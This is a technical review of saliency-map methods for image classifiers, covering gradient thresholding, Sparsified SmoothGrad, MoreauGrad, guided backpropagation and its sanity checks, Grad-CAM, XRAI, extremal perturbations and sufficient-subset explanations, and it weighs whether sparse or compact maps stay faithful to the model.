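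The resulting method did considerably better than IG. On 10,000 ImageNet photographs with the DenseNet-201 network, it scored 60.5 against 44.1 on an insertion test, which restores pixels in order of attribution and gives a higher score when the class probability rises quickly. On the deletion test, where lower is better, it scored 9.1 against 11.2. The method probably has an advantage on these tests because it produces its maps by masking parts of the image, as the tests do. It also penalises large total attribution and differences between neighbouring pixels, so its clean, compact maps do not come from local completeness alone.

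Others still defend completeness. *Not All CAMs Are Complete*, which deals with coarse maps like Grad-CAM's, calls it "the key to faithfulness" in its subtitle. Completeness can be useful for designing a method even if a useless map can also satisfy it, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to.

### Faults of the method or properties of the model

A cause is a fault of the method if the attribution changes while the model and the image stay the same. The clearest example is the haze from too few SmoothGrad samples, because adding samples reduces it. Other examples are the black areas that come from IG's baseline and the zero attribution that the simple gradient gives to a saturated feature.

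The background's influence on the score comes from the model. Most of the variation between seeds in simple gradient maps does too, since the gradient of a given network at a given image has one exact value. Smilkov and colleagues found further evidence that the model contributes to the speckle. When they added noise to the training images, the network's maps became cleaner, even without any averaging afterwards. They drew the maps the same way, so the improvement must have come from a change in the network.

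The network's derivatives do fluctuate sharply, but each one may describe the network's response only to image changes too small to see, and people read the saliency map as a guide to much larger changes.

Researchers don't yet know how much of the speckle in an ordinary map comes from each source. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* does not answer this question, but it smooths its maps to make them readable.

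## What is lost when a gradient map is made sparser?

The easiest way to clean up a speckled gradient map is to delete its small values without changing the trained network. This does no harm if those values are noise. But if some of them are real effects of pixels on the class score, the cleaner map leaves out part of what the model does, and readers can't tell this by looking at the map.

### Cutting small values

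Hard thresholding sets attributions to zero if their absolute value is at or below a chosen threshold and leaves the rest unchanged. Soft thresholding also moves the rest towards zero by the amount of the threshold. For example, with a threshold of 0.2, four pixels with attributions (0.9, −0.4, 0.1, 0.05) become (0.9, −0.4, 0, 0) under hard thresholding and (0.7, −0.2, 0, 0) under soft thresholding. The Gini index of the absolute values rises from 0.49 to 0.60 with hard thresholding and to 0.64 with soft thresholding. The soft version is sparser because it shrinks the smaller remaining attribution proportionally more, so the first pixel's attribution goes from 2.25 to 3.5 times the magnitude of the second's.

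The attributions add up to 0.65 before soft thresholding and 0.5 after. The difference of 0.15 is the sum of the two deleted pixels' attributions. The other two attributions also shrink, but one is positive and the other negative, so the changes cancel in the sum. If the second attribution were +0.4 instead of −0.4, the changes would not cancel, and the sum would fall from 1.45 to 0.9.

For an IG map, the original sum of 0.65 is the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline, so the soft-thresholded map, which sums to 0.5, no longer satisfies completeness. Multiplying every value by 1.3 brings the sum back to 0.65, but only by giving the surviving pixels attribution that IG had assigned to others. The simple gradient never satisfied completeness, but it does predict how the score responds to small changes, and thresholding alters that prediction. If all four pixels rise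 by 0.01, the simple gradient predicts that the score will rise by 0.0065, while the soft-thresholded map predicts 0.005.

Pixels with small attributions may matter together, even if each one hardly matters by itself. The usual reason for cutting them is based only on their individual effects. Suppose one pixel on a bird has attribution 1 and 200 pixels of sky have 0.01 each. A hard threshold of 0.02 deletes the sky pixels, which hold two-thirds of the total attribution.

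### Sparsified SmoothGrad

In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) propose Sparsified SmoothGrad, which makes gradient maps sparser before averaging them. The method makes noisy copies of the image and takes the absolute gradient of each. In each copy's gradient map, it sets the largest values, a chosen fraction τ of the total, to 1 and the rest to 0, then averages the maps. With τ at 0.1, a final value of 0.3 means that the gradient for that pixel value ranked in the top tenth in 30 per cent of the copies.

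Every copy contains the same number of ones, so the final map has the same sum for every model and every image. It can therefore satisfy completeness only by accident. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and with τ at 0.1 their attributions always add up to about 15,053.

Despite its name, the method may produce a map with hardly any zeros. A pixel's final value is zero only if the pixel falls outside the top tenth in every copy. If the gradients were pure noise, the chance of that over 50 copies would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a per cent. As the number of copies grew, all the values would approach 0.1 and the Gini index would approach 0. If instead the same tenth of pixels ranked highest in every copy, the index would be 0.9. The sparsity of the final map therefore depends on how consistently the same pixels rank in the top tenth.

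Levine and colleagues wanted a map that an attacker could not easily change, because a small alteration to a photograph can completely rearrange the gradient map without changing the predicted class. They derived a guarantee that, for alterations up to a given size, at least a certain number of the K strongest pixels remain among the K strongest. For a rescaled version of ordinary SmoothGrad, this guarantee was worthless with the usual 50 noisy copies and still unsatisfactory with 8,192.

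Deleting the small values was not enough to fix this. Levine and colleagues tried a relaxed variant that zeroes the small values but keeps the large ones in proportion to each other. Its guarantee was again close to worthless until they set the top 1 per cent of values to 1, which made it nearly as good as the full method's. Capping the extreme values evidently played a crucial part. But a robust map need not be faithful, since a map that always highlights the top left corner would be perfectly robust.

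### MoreauGrad with an L1 penalty

Zhang and Farnia (2023), in *MoreauGrad*, build the cut into an optimisation problem. For an image x with class score g(x), their method looks for an altered image x̃ that minimises

g(x̃) + ‖x̃ − x‖² / (2ρ)

The first term falls as the class score falls, while the second grows with the squared size of the alteration. A larger ρ allows larger alterations. Each pixel's attribution is the amount it was lowered, divided by ρ. The expression's derivative is zero at the minimum, so (x − x̃)/ρ = ∇g(x̃). MoreauGrad is therefore the simple gradient at a slightly altered image.

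The sparse version adds a penalty η‖x̃ − x‖₁, η times the sum of the absolute changes (the L1 norm). A pixel therefore stays unchanged, and gets zero attribution, unless changing it would lower the score by more than η per unit. For a linear classifier with weights (0.9, −0.4, 0.1, 0.05) and η = 0.2, the result is (0.7, −0.2, 0, 0), the same as the soft thresholding above. For a neural network, the same thresholding applies to the gradient at the altered image. The method has no baseline, and its attributions need not add up to any difference in output.

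A group version thresholds blocks of adjacent pixels instead of single pixels. It deletes a block if the square root of its summed squares is below the threshold, and otherwise shrinks all its pixels by the same factor. Suppose the four pixels form the blocks (0.9, 0.05) and (−0.4, 0.1), with the threshold still at 0.2. The blocks become about (0.70, 0.04) and (−0.21, 0.05), so the two weak pixels survive because each shares a block with a strong one. This makes the map more compact, but whether a weak pixel is kept now depends on where the block boundaries lie.

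Zhang and Farnia justify the sparsity as prior knowledge, because in several image tasks a relatively small group of pixels can completely determine the label. This is an assumption about the task, and the researcher's choice of η determines how strongly the map conforms to it. To compare their method with Sparsified SmoothGrad, Zhang and Farnia adjusted η to give the maps a standard level of sparsity. The number of bright pixels in such a map is therefore not evidence of how many pixels the network uses.

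The paper also proves a limit on how much the map can change when the image changes slightly. The limit is the same with and without the L1 penalty, so the guarantee comes from the smoothing, and making the map sparser does not strengthen it.

Sparse maps can be used to explain a network's mistakes. In one example, a network classified a photograph of a gas pump as a tricycle, and the sparse map highlighted a person between two wheels. That is a believable reason for the error, and the map makes it easy to see. One could test whether it is the actual reason by erasing the wheels and running the classifier again.

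### An example of the loss

A removal test deletes pixels in the order of their attributions and records how much the model's output falls. In *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024) give an example in which they sparsify the simple gradient map of one image. Its Gini index rises from 41.64 to 71.53 per cent, but its removal score drops to 17.16 per cent of the original map's. They take this as an argument against altering maps after training, and propose training the network differently instead.

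Much of this drop could come from ties. Thresholding keeps the nonzero pixels in their original order, so the test deletes the same pixels in the same order for both maps until all of these are gone. After that, the original map still ranks the remaining pixels, but the sparsified map sets them all to zero. The test has to break these ties somehow, such as by working through the image from the top left corner. If the sparsification was a plain cut-off, the entire drop must come from this later stage.

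The drop would still be meaningful. If deleting the weak pixels in their original order lowers the output faster than deleting them in an arbitrary order, their small values contained information about the model. But breaking ties by position may do worse than a random order, for instance by deleting a strip of empty sky first, and the score would then exaggerate the loss.

The paper's supplement reports how far several sparsified maps fall short after 20, 50 and 100 steps of removal. The first row uses the simple gradient as the baseline, and the other two use SmoothGrad.

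| Sparsified map | Loss after 20 steps | Loss after 50 steps | Loss after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient, sparsified | 2.75% | 18.93% | 36.16% |
| Sparsified SmoothGrad | 25.34% | 24.84% | 18.13% |
| Sparse MoreauGrad | 11.29% | 32.32% | 45.61% |

The first row shows the pattern that ties would produce, with almost no loss at first and more once the test reaches the deleted pixels. Even after 100 steps, the loss is less than half of the 83 per cent in the opening example. Sparsified SmoothGrad does worse from the start, which ties among zeros cannot easily explain. It replaces the size of each gradient with a count of how often the gradient was large, which can reorder the strongest pixels. In the third row, part of the loss may come from the difference between MoreauGrad and SmoothGrad rather than from sparsity.

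All of these percentages are relative to the score of an unsparsified map. In the opening example, 100 per cent is the simple gradient's score on that image, even if that score was poor, and a better map could in principle exceed it. Gong and colleagues also give 100 per cent to a map from their differently trained network. That map is the network's own simple gradient, so it would get 100 per cent however badly it did in the removal test.

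### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation removes signals inside the network instead of pixels from the finished map. The simple gradient comes from passing a signal backwards from the class score to the pixels, and each ReLU that was off in the forward pass blocks it. Guided backpropagation also blocks the signal wherever it is negative. This is meant to keep features that count against the class from cluttering the picture of what counts for it.

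But the negative signals also make some attributions cancel. Suppose a pixel feeds two active units, with a weight of 1 to each. Raising the first unit's output by 1 raises the score by 2, and raising the second's by 1 lowers it by 2. The pixel then has no effect on the score, and its simple gradient is 0. Guided backpropagation blocks the second signal and gives the pixel an attribution of 2. If the second unit lowered the score by 3 instead, the simple gradient would be −1, but guided backpropagation would still give +2. Guided backpropagation therefore violates completeness, even if one multiplies the attributions by the change from a baseline. In the first case, raising the pixel by 1 from its baseline leaves the score unchanged, but the product is 2.

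Rectified Gradient, the method of Kim and colleagues, has a stricter rule. It multiplies each unit's activation by the gradient signal arriving from the layer above, and passes the signal on only if the product exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of zero, this is guided backpropagation, because an active unit's activation is always positive and the product is therefore positive only when the signal is. With a threshold of 0.3, a unit with activation 5 and signal 0.1 passes, because the product is 0.5. A unit with activation 0.1 and signal 2 has a product of 0.2 and is blocked, even though its signal is 20 times larger.

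The method applies the rule at every layer to keep background noise from growing on the way back to the pixels. Like guided backpropagation, it discards negative contributions, but it also discards weak positive ones. Its attributions therefore do not add up to the change in output.

### Scrambling the weights

If a saliency map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues tested this by replacing the weights of Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, with random numbers. They did this in 17 stages, starting at the output and ending with a completely random network, and after each stage they compared the new maps with the originals.

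The simple gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, but the guided backpropagation maps showed no change however many layers were random. The same happened with a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. In the example shown, guided backpropagation gives practically the same sharp picture for the trained network and for one with entirely random weights, so a doctor could not use the picture to tell whether the network had learned anything.

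With IG, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several stages of randomization, because IG multiplies by the pixel values, which do not depend on the network. The ranking of the pixels by absolute attribution also remained similar, but with the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised over 95 per cent of them. Such a network cannot have learned what a zero looks like. The guided backpropagation map for a handwritten zero changed, but still showed positive attribution over most of the digit.

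They traced the sharp outlines to the way image networks process pixels, using a toy network with a single 3 by 3 filter, ReLUs and a sum. A pixel's gradient depends only on which of the nine units around it are on. In an even patch of the image, these units are all on or all off, so neighbouring pixels get the same gradient. At an edge, the pattern changes and so does the gradient, even if the filter is random. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced pictures strikingly similar to those of guided backpropagation.

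Later work repeated part of the result. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compared eight methods and found that all the methods that leave the backward calculation unmodified responded when the weights were randomized. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, repeats the conclusion that methods like guided backpropagation cannot effectively help users understand a model, despite good results on other measures.

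### Objections to the test

The choice of images may have decided the outcome. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture. A trained network should respond to the digit, and a random network will too because the picture contains nothing else, so similar maps from the two networks may both be right.

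They therefore designed tasks in which the trained network has to ignore something that a random network would not. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape, both with 99 per cent accuracy. In the examples they show, guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. In another task, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, with only one determining the label. The map highlighted only the espresso for a network trained on this task, which reached about 77 per cent accuracy, but highlighted both objects for a random network.

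Guided backpropagation can therefore depend on what the network has learned. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer the simple gradient, because both methods pass on a suitable task. In practice, though, many photographs show one main object, and for those a sharp guided backpropagation map may look the same whether or not the network has learned anything, so someone who has only the map cannot tell whether it has.

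Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, found a more basic flaw, which is that noise passes. A common way to compare two maps is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a small patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If one map is noise unrelated to the other, the covariance is about zero and so is the similarity, which counts as an excellent result. A method that drew fresh noise for every network would therefore pass easily. As a calibration, Adebayo and colleagues compared simple gradient maps with random noise and got an average SSIM of 0.00027.

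Simple gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, which may partly explain their good result on the test. The test cannot distinguish a map that changes because the model changed from one that would have changed anyway.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot respond to it. They kept the first 12 layers of a VGG-16 network, randomised the rest and computed maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among the units of each layer in turn, working backwards. The lake, the grass and areas of skin appeared unimportant in the maps both before and after randomisation. In residual networks, where signals can also bypass layers, randomising a single layer can leave even the class scores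 largely unchanged.

This argument is convincing for partly random networks, but it does not explain the most damaging result. Guided backpropagation produced the same picture even when all the weights were random and no trained lower layers remained to preserve anything. Yona and Greenfeld's explanation, that a random network also responds to the only object in the image, fits that result better.

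The strongest evidence for guided backpropagation comes from how the model behaves when parts of the image are blurred. Binder and colleagues replaced patches 15 pixels wide with a blurred copy, in the order each map ranked them. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the simple gradient and IG. Using patches may favour these methods, because a few scattered bright pixels are a poor guide to which patch matters. Still, a map can highlight places that matter to the trained network even if a random network would have produced a similar map, because trained networks often rely on the main object and its edges.

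These results make it unwise to rank methods by how much their maps change, because a method that passes the test may be producing noise and one that fails may still find the right region. Failure does show that, on the images tested, a map's sharpness was not evidence that the map depended on what the network had learned.

### Guided IG

Guided IG keeps completeness. It changes the path that IG takes from the baseline to the image, rather than setting any attributions to zero by rule. Ordinary IG changes all pixels together in a straight line. In its simplest form, Guided IG moves only the pixels with the smallest absolute derivatives at each step, leaving those with large derivatives until later. This is meant to bring irrelevant pixels to their final values while their gradients are small, so that the noisy stretches of the straight path do not add to their attributions.

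The sum is still right because, along any continuous path, the products of gradient and pixel change add up to the difference in output between the two ends. But how the total is divided between the pixels depends on the path. For example, the function F = (x₁ + 0.1) · x₂ rises from 0 at a baseline of (0, 0) to 1.1 at an image of (1, 1), and ordinary IG gives the first pixel 0.5 and the second 0.6.

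At the baseline, the derivative is 0 for the first pixel and 0.1 for the second, so Guided IG moves the first pixel first. Its derivative stays at 0 while the second pixel is at 0, so it reaches 1 without receiving any attribution. The second pixel then moves from 0 to 1 with a derivative of 1.1. The resulting attributions, 0 and 1.1, are complete and as sparse as a map of two pixels can be. Yet setting the first pixel back to 0 lowers the output from 1.1 to 0.1, so the map gives no attribution to a pixel whose removal eliminates almost the whole output.

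The thousands of pixels in a real image interact less neatly, and the full method can limit such effects by forcing the path to stay closer to the straight line. The example shows only that a path can remove a real dependence as easily as it removes noise, and that checking the sum will not reveal the loss.

### Is the deleted part noise?

A small gradient value is a poor sign of noise. Some gradients are noise, such as those on the uninformative square in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but part of that square survived in the IG and SmoothGrad maps even after a cut of the weakest 95 per cent. This weakens the usual defence of all these methods, which is that they delete noise and so lose nothing of value. Zhang and Farnia, for instance, describe their sparse maps as erasing less relevant pixels, such as those in the background.

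Cutting can also delete real effects that are as weak as the noise. If the gradients of single noisy copies vary with a standard deviation of s, the haze in a SmoothGrad map of 50 copies has an average brightness of about 0.11s. This haze hides a real effect of 0.1s spread over a large area of background, and a threshold high enough to clear the haze, such as 0.4s, removes nearly all of the real effect too. Averaging more copies is slower than cutting, but it can separate the two because it removes only the part of the haze that comes from sampling. With 5,000 copies, the haze falls to about 0.01s, while the real effect stays at 0.1s and becomes visible.

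## How do region and mask methods pick out a small part of the image?

Region and mask methods work with larger pieces of the image from the start, whereas a gradient map gives every pixel its own attribution and any cleaning happens afterwards. Some of these region and mask methods combine scores over the cells of a grid or over patches of similar colour. Others hide most of the image, run the classifier on what is left and search for a small part that keeps the class score high. The resulting maps are concentrated partly because of how the network behaves and partly because of rules the researcher chose.

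### Grad-CAM

A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position in the image. Its output is a stack of feature maps, and each feature map is a grid showing how strongly one filter responded in each place. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, combine the feature maps of the last such layer into one saliency map. They first give each feature map Aₖ a weight:

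αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here y is the class score and the sum runs over all Z cells of the grid, so αₖ is the average derivative of the score with respect to a cell. They then add up the weighted feature maps and set negative results to zero:

L(i, j) = ReLU(Σ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

Suppose there are two feature maps, with weights 2 and −1. A cell with activations 3 and 1 gets 5. A cell with activations 1 and 4 gets −2, which the ReLU changes to 0. Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because negative cells probably belong to other classes. Without it, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the target object.

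Grad-CAM computes its map on a coarse grid and then enlarges it to the size of the image. In many residual networks, the last convolutional layer has a grid of 7 by 7 cells for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels after enlargement. The usual enlargement also blends neighbouring cells, which turns a single bright cell into a soft spot about 64 pixels wide, or up to 8 per cent of the image. Grad-CAM therefore cannot produce speckle, whatever the network computes. The grid makes the map compact but not necessarily sparse, because all 49 cells may be bright.

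In a deep network, the activations in one cell can also depend on most of the photograph, so a bright cell does not mean that the network used only the 1,024 pixels beneath it. If the activations depended on scattered pixels, Grad-CAM would still show one compact spot.

Averaging the derivatives can put attribution in the wrong place. Suppose a feature map has two cells, both with activation 1, and the later layers use only the top one. The derivatives are 1 and 0, so their average, the map's weight, is 0.5, and Grad-CAM gives 0.5 to both cells. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) reports this error in practice. In a network trained so that it could not use the lower part of the image, most Grad-CAM-type methods still gave that part positive scores.

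This error cannot occur at the last convolutional layer of a network that simply averages each feature map and takes a weighted sum of the averages, as standard residual networks do. The derivative is then the same in every cell of a feature map. Before the ReLU, the saliency map's values add up to the class score, apart from any constant term, so the map divides the score exactly among the cells.

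### XRAI

*XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) divides the image into pieces that follow the edges in the photograph instead of a grid. A standard algorithm finds segments of similar colour at six scales, which gives overlapping segments from small to large. XRAI discards segments smaller than 20 pixels and widens the rest by 5 pixels to include the edges around them.

XRAI then computes IG attributions twice, once with a black baseline and once with a white one. A pixel of brightness x differs from black by x and from white by 1 − x. These differences always add up to 1, so dark and bright pixels have the same total weight. With a black baseline alone, a black beetle got almost no attribution at its centre.

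XRAI starts with an empty mask and adds one segment at a time. At each step, it takes the part of each remaining segment that is outside the mask, divides the sum of its attributions by its area, and adds the segment with the highest result. If a segment of 100 pixels has a total attribution of 0.2 and one of 1,000 pixels has 0.5, XRAI adds the smaller one first because it has more attribution per pixel. Kapishnikov and colleagues included the existing mask in this calculation for their published results, but they note that leaving it out can work better.

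The process continues until the mask covers the image or no segments remain. This ranks the regions, and the reader decides how much of the ranking to display. In a photograph of two goldfinches, the top 3 per cent of the area shows one bird and the top 10 per cent shows both.

Adding up signed attributions over a segment cancels much of the noise. Suppose each of the segment's 1,000 pixels has a real effect of 0.0002 and independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. The effect is too small to see in any single pixel, but it adds up to 0.2 over the segment, while the summed noise has a standard deviation of only about 0.03. Thresholding single pixels would delete most of that effect. The advantage of summing shrinks if neighbouring pixels have similar errors.

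Real effects of opposite sign within a segment also cancel. If a bird's beak raises the score by 0.3 and its markings lower it by 0.3, a segment containing both has a total of zero. Kapishnikov and colleagues present removing such regions as a benefit, which it is if the attributions are noise. *Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (2022), which used XRAI to explain which parts of a phone screen look tappable, warns that summarising attributions by region may leave out important details.

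The segments' outlines come from colour edges in the photograph, which people also use to recognise objects, although Kapishnikov and colleagues say the algorithm does not explicitly favour segments that match human perception. The network affects only the order of the segments, so a crisp outline around a bird is not evidence that the network separates the bird from its background.

### Extremal perturbations

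A mask method can test the network directly by hiding part of the image and recording the new score. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, look for the part that keeps the score highest. A mask m has a value between 0 (hidden) and 1 (visible) for every pixel. Earlier work by Fong and Vedaldi had maximised

Φ(m ⊗ x) − λ‖m‖₁ − βS(m)

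where Φ is the class score, m ⊗ x is the image with the mask applied, ‖m‖₁ is the visible area and S(m) is a penalty for irregular shapes. The trouble is that the size of the mask depends on λ and β, and there is no natural exchange rate between class score, area and irregularity. The 2019 method fixes the area instead. For a given fraction a of the image, it finds the mask of that area with the highest score.

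To enforce the area, the method sorts the mask's values and compares them with the ideal list. For ten pixels and an area of 20 per cent, that list is eight zeros followed by two ones. The method penalises the squared difference between the two lists with a very large weight, so the final mask's values are close to zero or one and its area is nearly right.

Without further limits, the search tends to find patterns that exploit quirks of the network, as adversarial attacks do. Fong and colleagues therefore allow only smooth masks. Ordinary blurring would smooth a mask but could leave no pixel fully visible. For example, blurring a row of mask values 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 with the weights ¼, ½, ¼ gives 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0. They instead give each pixel the largest weighted value in its neighbourhood, rather than the sum. With the weights ½, 1, ½, the row becomes 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0, which is smooth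 but still reaches 1. Each visible pixel makes its neighbours at least partly visible, so the mask consists of rounded patches.

Mask methods have to replace the hidden pixels with something. Fong and colleagues blur them, with more blur where the mask is lower, and mention fading to black as another option. Blurring avoids adding hard black shapes, but it leaves broad colours in place. A blurred sea is still blue, so a mask that shows only a boat does not prove that the network could classify the image without the sea.

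To choose the area, the method computes masks for 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of the image and takes the smallest that scores at least as high as the full photograph. The resulting claim that no smaller mask would reach that score holds only among the six areas tested, for masks that are smooth enough, and if the search has found the best mask for each area.

The scores at different areas are more informative than any one mask. If a network averaged equal evidence from the whole image, the 5 per cent mask would still show one neat, rounded patch, because the method always selects some area and imposes a rounded shape. But the score would climb slowly as the area grew. For a photograph of a porcupine, the score passed that of the full image at an area of about 15 per cent. That early rise reflects the network's behaviour, at least when the surroundings are blurred.

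Fong and colleagues also checked whether the score rises with every increase in area up to the chosen one. It did for 98.45 per cent of ImageNet validation images, which they take as a sign that the network accumulates evidence steadily. But if they used the same six areas for this check, an image whose chosen area is 5 or 10 per cent passes automatically, because it has fewer than two smaller areas to compare.

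Newer mask methods still have settings that control the mask's size. *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (2025) looks for a mask that preserves a ResNet-18's internal activations as well as its answer. One mask keeps about 5 per cent of the pixels, and another keeps roughly 2 per cent of a photograph of an otter, mainly the face and fur. The paper attributes the tiny masks to heavy penalties on area and on differences between neighbouring pixels. The network still gives the same label, but the 2 per cent figure does not measure how much of the otter it normally uses.

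### Adding regions one at a time

Other methods build up the visible part from ready-made regions. *Less is More* (2024) divides the image into patches, groups them using an existing saliency map, and repeatedly adds the group that most improves an objective. This greedy search is fast, but it chooses each group only for its immediate improvement, without considering later additions.

Greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 63 per cent of the best possible value for the same number of regions if the objective is submodular and adding a region never lowers it. Submodular means that a region never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set within it. The earlier example of a classifier that needs only one of an owl's eyes fits this definition, because the second eye adds nothing to the score. But if a bicycle scores 0.1 with only its wheels visible, 0.1 with only its frame and 0.8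 with both, the frame adds 0.1 on its own and 0.7 after the wheels, so the objective is not submodular. A greedy search might then choose a patch of road that scores 0.2 over either part of the bicycle.

*Less is More* proved that its objective was submodular, on the assumption that each added region contributes to the explanation. In an extended version with the same main title, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025) dropped this claim because regions of a real image may reinforce or interfere with each other. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) treats submodularity as only approximate but maintains that greedy search is still effective.

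Chen and colleagues' method, LiMA, no longer needs an existing saliency map. It ranks regions by picking out the most and least useful at the same time, which makes it 1.6 times faster than a plain greedy search. They report average improvements of 36.3 per cent on insertion tests and 39.6 per cent on deletion tests, where LiMA probably has the same advantage as Haddad and colleagues' masking method.

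When a prediction is wrong, LiMA can also search for a small region that makes the model give the correct answer. This can reveal which parts of the picture misled the model. Because such a search can find strong evidence for a class the model did not choose, a small region with a high score need not be the reason for the original decision.

### Sufficient subsets

A sufficient subset need not consist of patches or segments. In *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018), it is a set of pixels S that satisfies

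f(x_S) ≥ τ

where f is the probability of the predicted class, x_S is the image with all pixels outside S masked, and τ is a threshold such as 0.9. The set should also be minimal, so that no smaller set within it would do. There is no reward for smoothness and no requirement that the pixels touch.

Carter and colleagues find such sets by backward selection. They start with the whole image, mask each remaining pixel separately, and permanently remove the one whose masking lowers the probability least. They repeat this until no pixels are left, then restore pixels in reverse order of removal until the probability reaches the threshold.

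Suppose an image has three pixels, A, B and C, and the threshold is a probability of 0.9. Masking A gives a probability of 0.96, masking B gives 0.95 and masking C gives 0.70, so A is masked first. With A masked, also masking B gives 0.92 and also masking C gives 0.30, so B is masked next and C last. Restoring C alone gives 0.92, which is above the threshold, so C is the sufficient subset. The search continues until every pixel is masked, even after the probability falls below the threshold, because it may rise again as more pixels are masked.

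Carter and colleagues replace the masked pixels with their average value over the dataset. They also considered zeros, but these affected predictions more and so seemed to add unwanted information. After finding one subset, they mask it and look for another in the remaining pixels, since one image can contain several.

Masking any one further pixel in the resulting subset takes the probability below the threshold, but a different, smaller subset may also meet the threshold. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) proves that finding the smallest subset is NP-complete when the hidden pixels have fixed values, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Even getting reasonably close to the smallest size is intractable in the worst case.

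Papers also differ on what counts as preserving the prediction. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) keeps whole image segments, blurs the rest and requires 90 per cent of the original score. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) requires only that the class stay the same. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) argues against thresholds, because any combination of patches is sufficient if the threshold is low enough. It searches for approximately minimal sets of pixels that preserve the top class and finds that larger models tend to have smaller sets, in more distinct places. For one picture of a seashell, ResNet-152 needed very few pixels, and they were in a completely different region from the pixels other models used.

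### Overinterpretation

When a method doesn't require the pixels to form patches, the subsets it picks can look like nonsense. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) applied backward selection to three kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10, whose images measure 32 by 32 pixels. They kept the last 5 per cent of pixels to survive, about 51 out of 1,024, and set the rest to zero, which is the average value after normalisation, so the images look to a person like a few coloured dots.

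The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly. The last two columns are for new networks trained only on such reduced images.

| Network | Full images | Selected 5% | Random 5% | Trained on selected 5% | Trained on random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 10.0 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 10.1 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
| VGG16 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 10.0 | 92.6 | 53.7 |

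The original networks did almost as well on the selected pixels as on full images, and were slightly more confident. With random pixels, they did no better than guessing among the ten classes.

Four people classified 100 of these images, all of which the networks had classified correctly with at least 99 per cent confidence. The people were right 19.2 per cent of the time when they could see 5 per cent of the pixels, and they did better when they could see more. People shown complete images were right roughly 94 per cent of the time.

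The original procedure would need about 4 billion runs of the network for an ImageNet photograph of 299 by 299 pixels, so Carter, Jain and colleagues used gradients to choose many pixels at a time. On average, 9.14 per cent of the image was enough for Inception v3 to reach 90 per cent confidence. The selected pixels often lay near the border, outside the object. In a photograph of a pizza they were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table, and in one of a traffic light they were in the sky.

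These maps are sparse but far from compact, which contradicts what extremal perturbations suggest. Using that method, Fong and colleagues found that the foreground object, or a distinctive part of it, was usually sufficient. The two studies used different networks, fills and thresholds, but the smoothness rule probably explains much of the difference, because it excludes scattered dots.

### Is the model, the explanation or the masking at fault?

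Carter, Jain and colleagues blame the model and its training data. They say a network "overinterprets" an image when it finds strong evidence in pixels that mean nothing to people. If a network uses such pixels, a faithful explanation must show them, and a method that favours sensible-looking regions will mislead its users. This is a serious objection to assuming that compact explanations are better.

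Their main evidence is that new networks trained on only the selected pixels reached 93 to 95 per cent accuracy. They conclude that the dots contain real patterns that also occur in unseen images. But backward selection starts from the whole image and its predicted class, so the positions of the remaining pixels may reveal the class even if their colours do not. If the dots for ships tended to lie lower than those for birds, a new network could learn that difference. The comparison with a random 5 per cent of pixels does not control for this, because random positions carry no information about the class. Training a network on the positions alone, with all the remaining pixels set to the same colour, would show how much the positions reveal.

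The positions of the selected pixels also depend on the search algorithm. For ResNet20, the pixels clustered along the bottom edge of the image because of how the algorithm broke ties. The faster, gradient-based search also favoured the edges of CIFAR-10 images, whereas the original search had given different patterns. Both searches found sufficient subsets, but the clustering is weak evidence that the network depends on borders when it sees a complete image.

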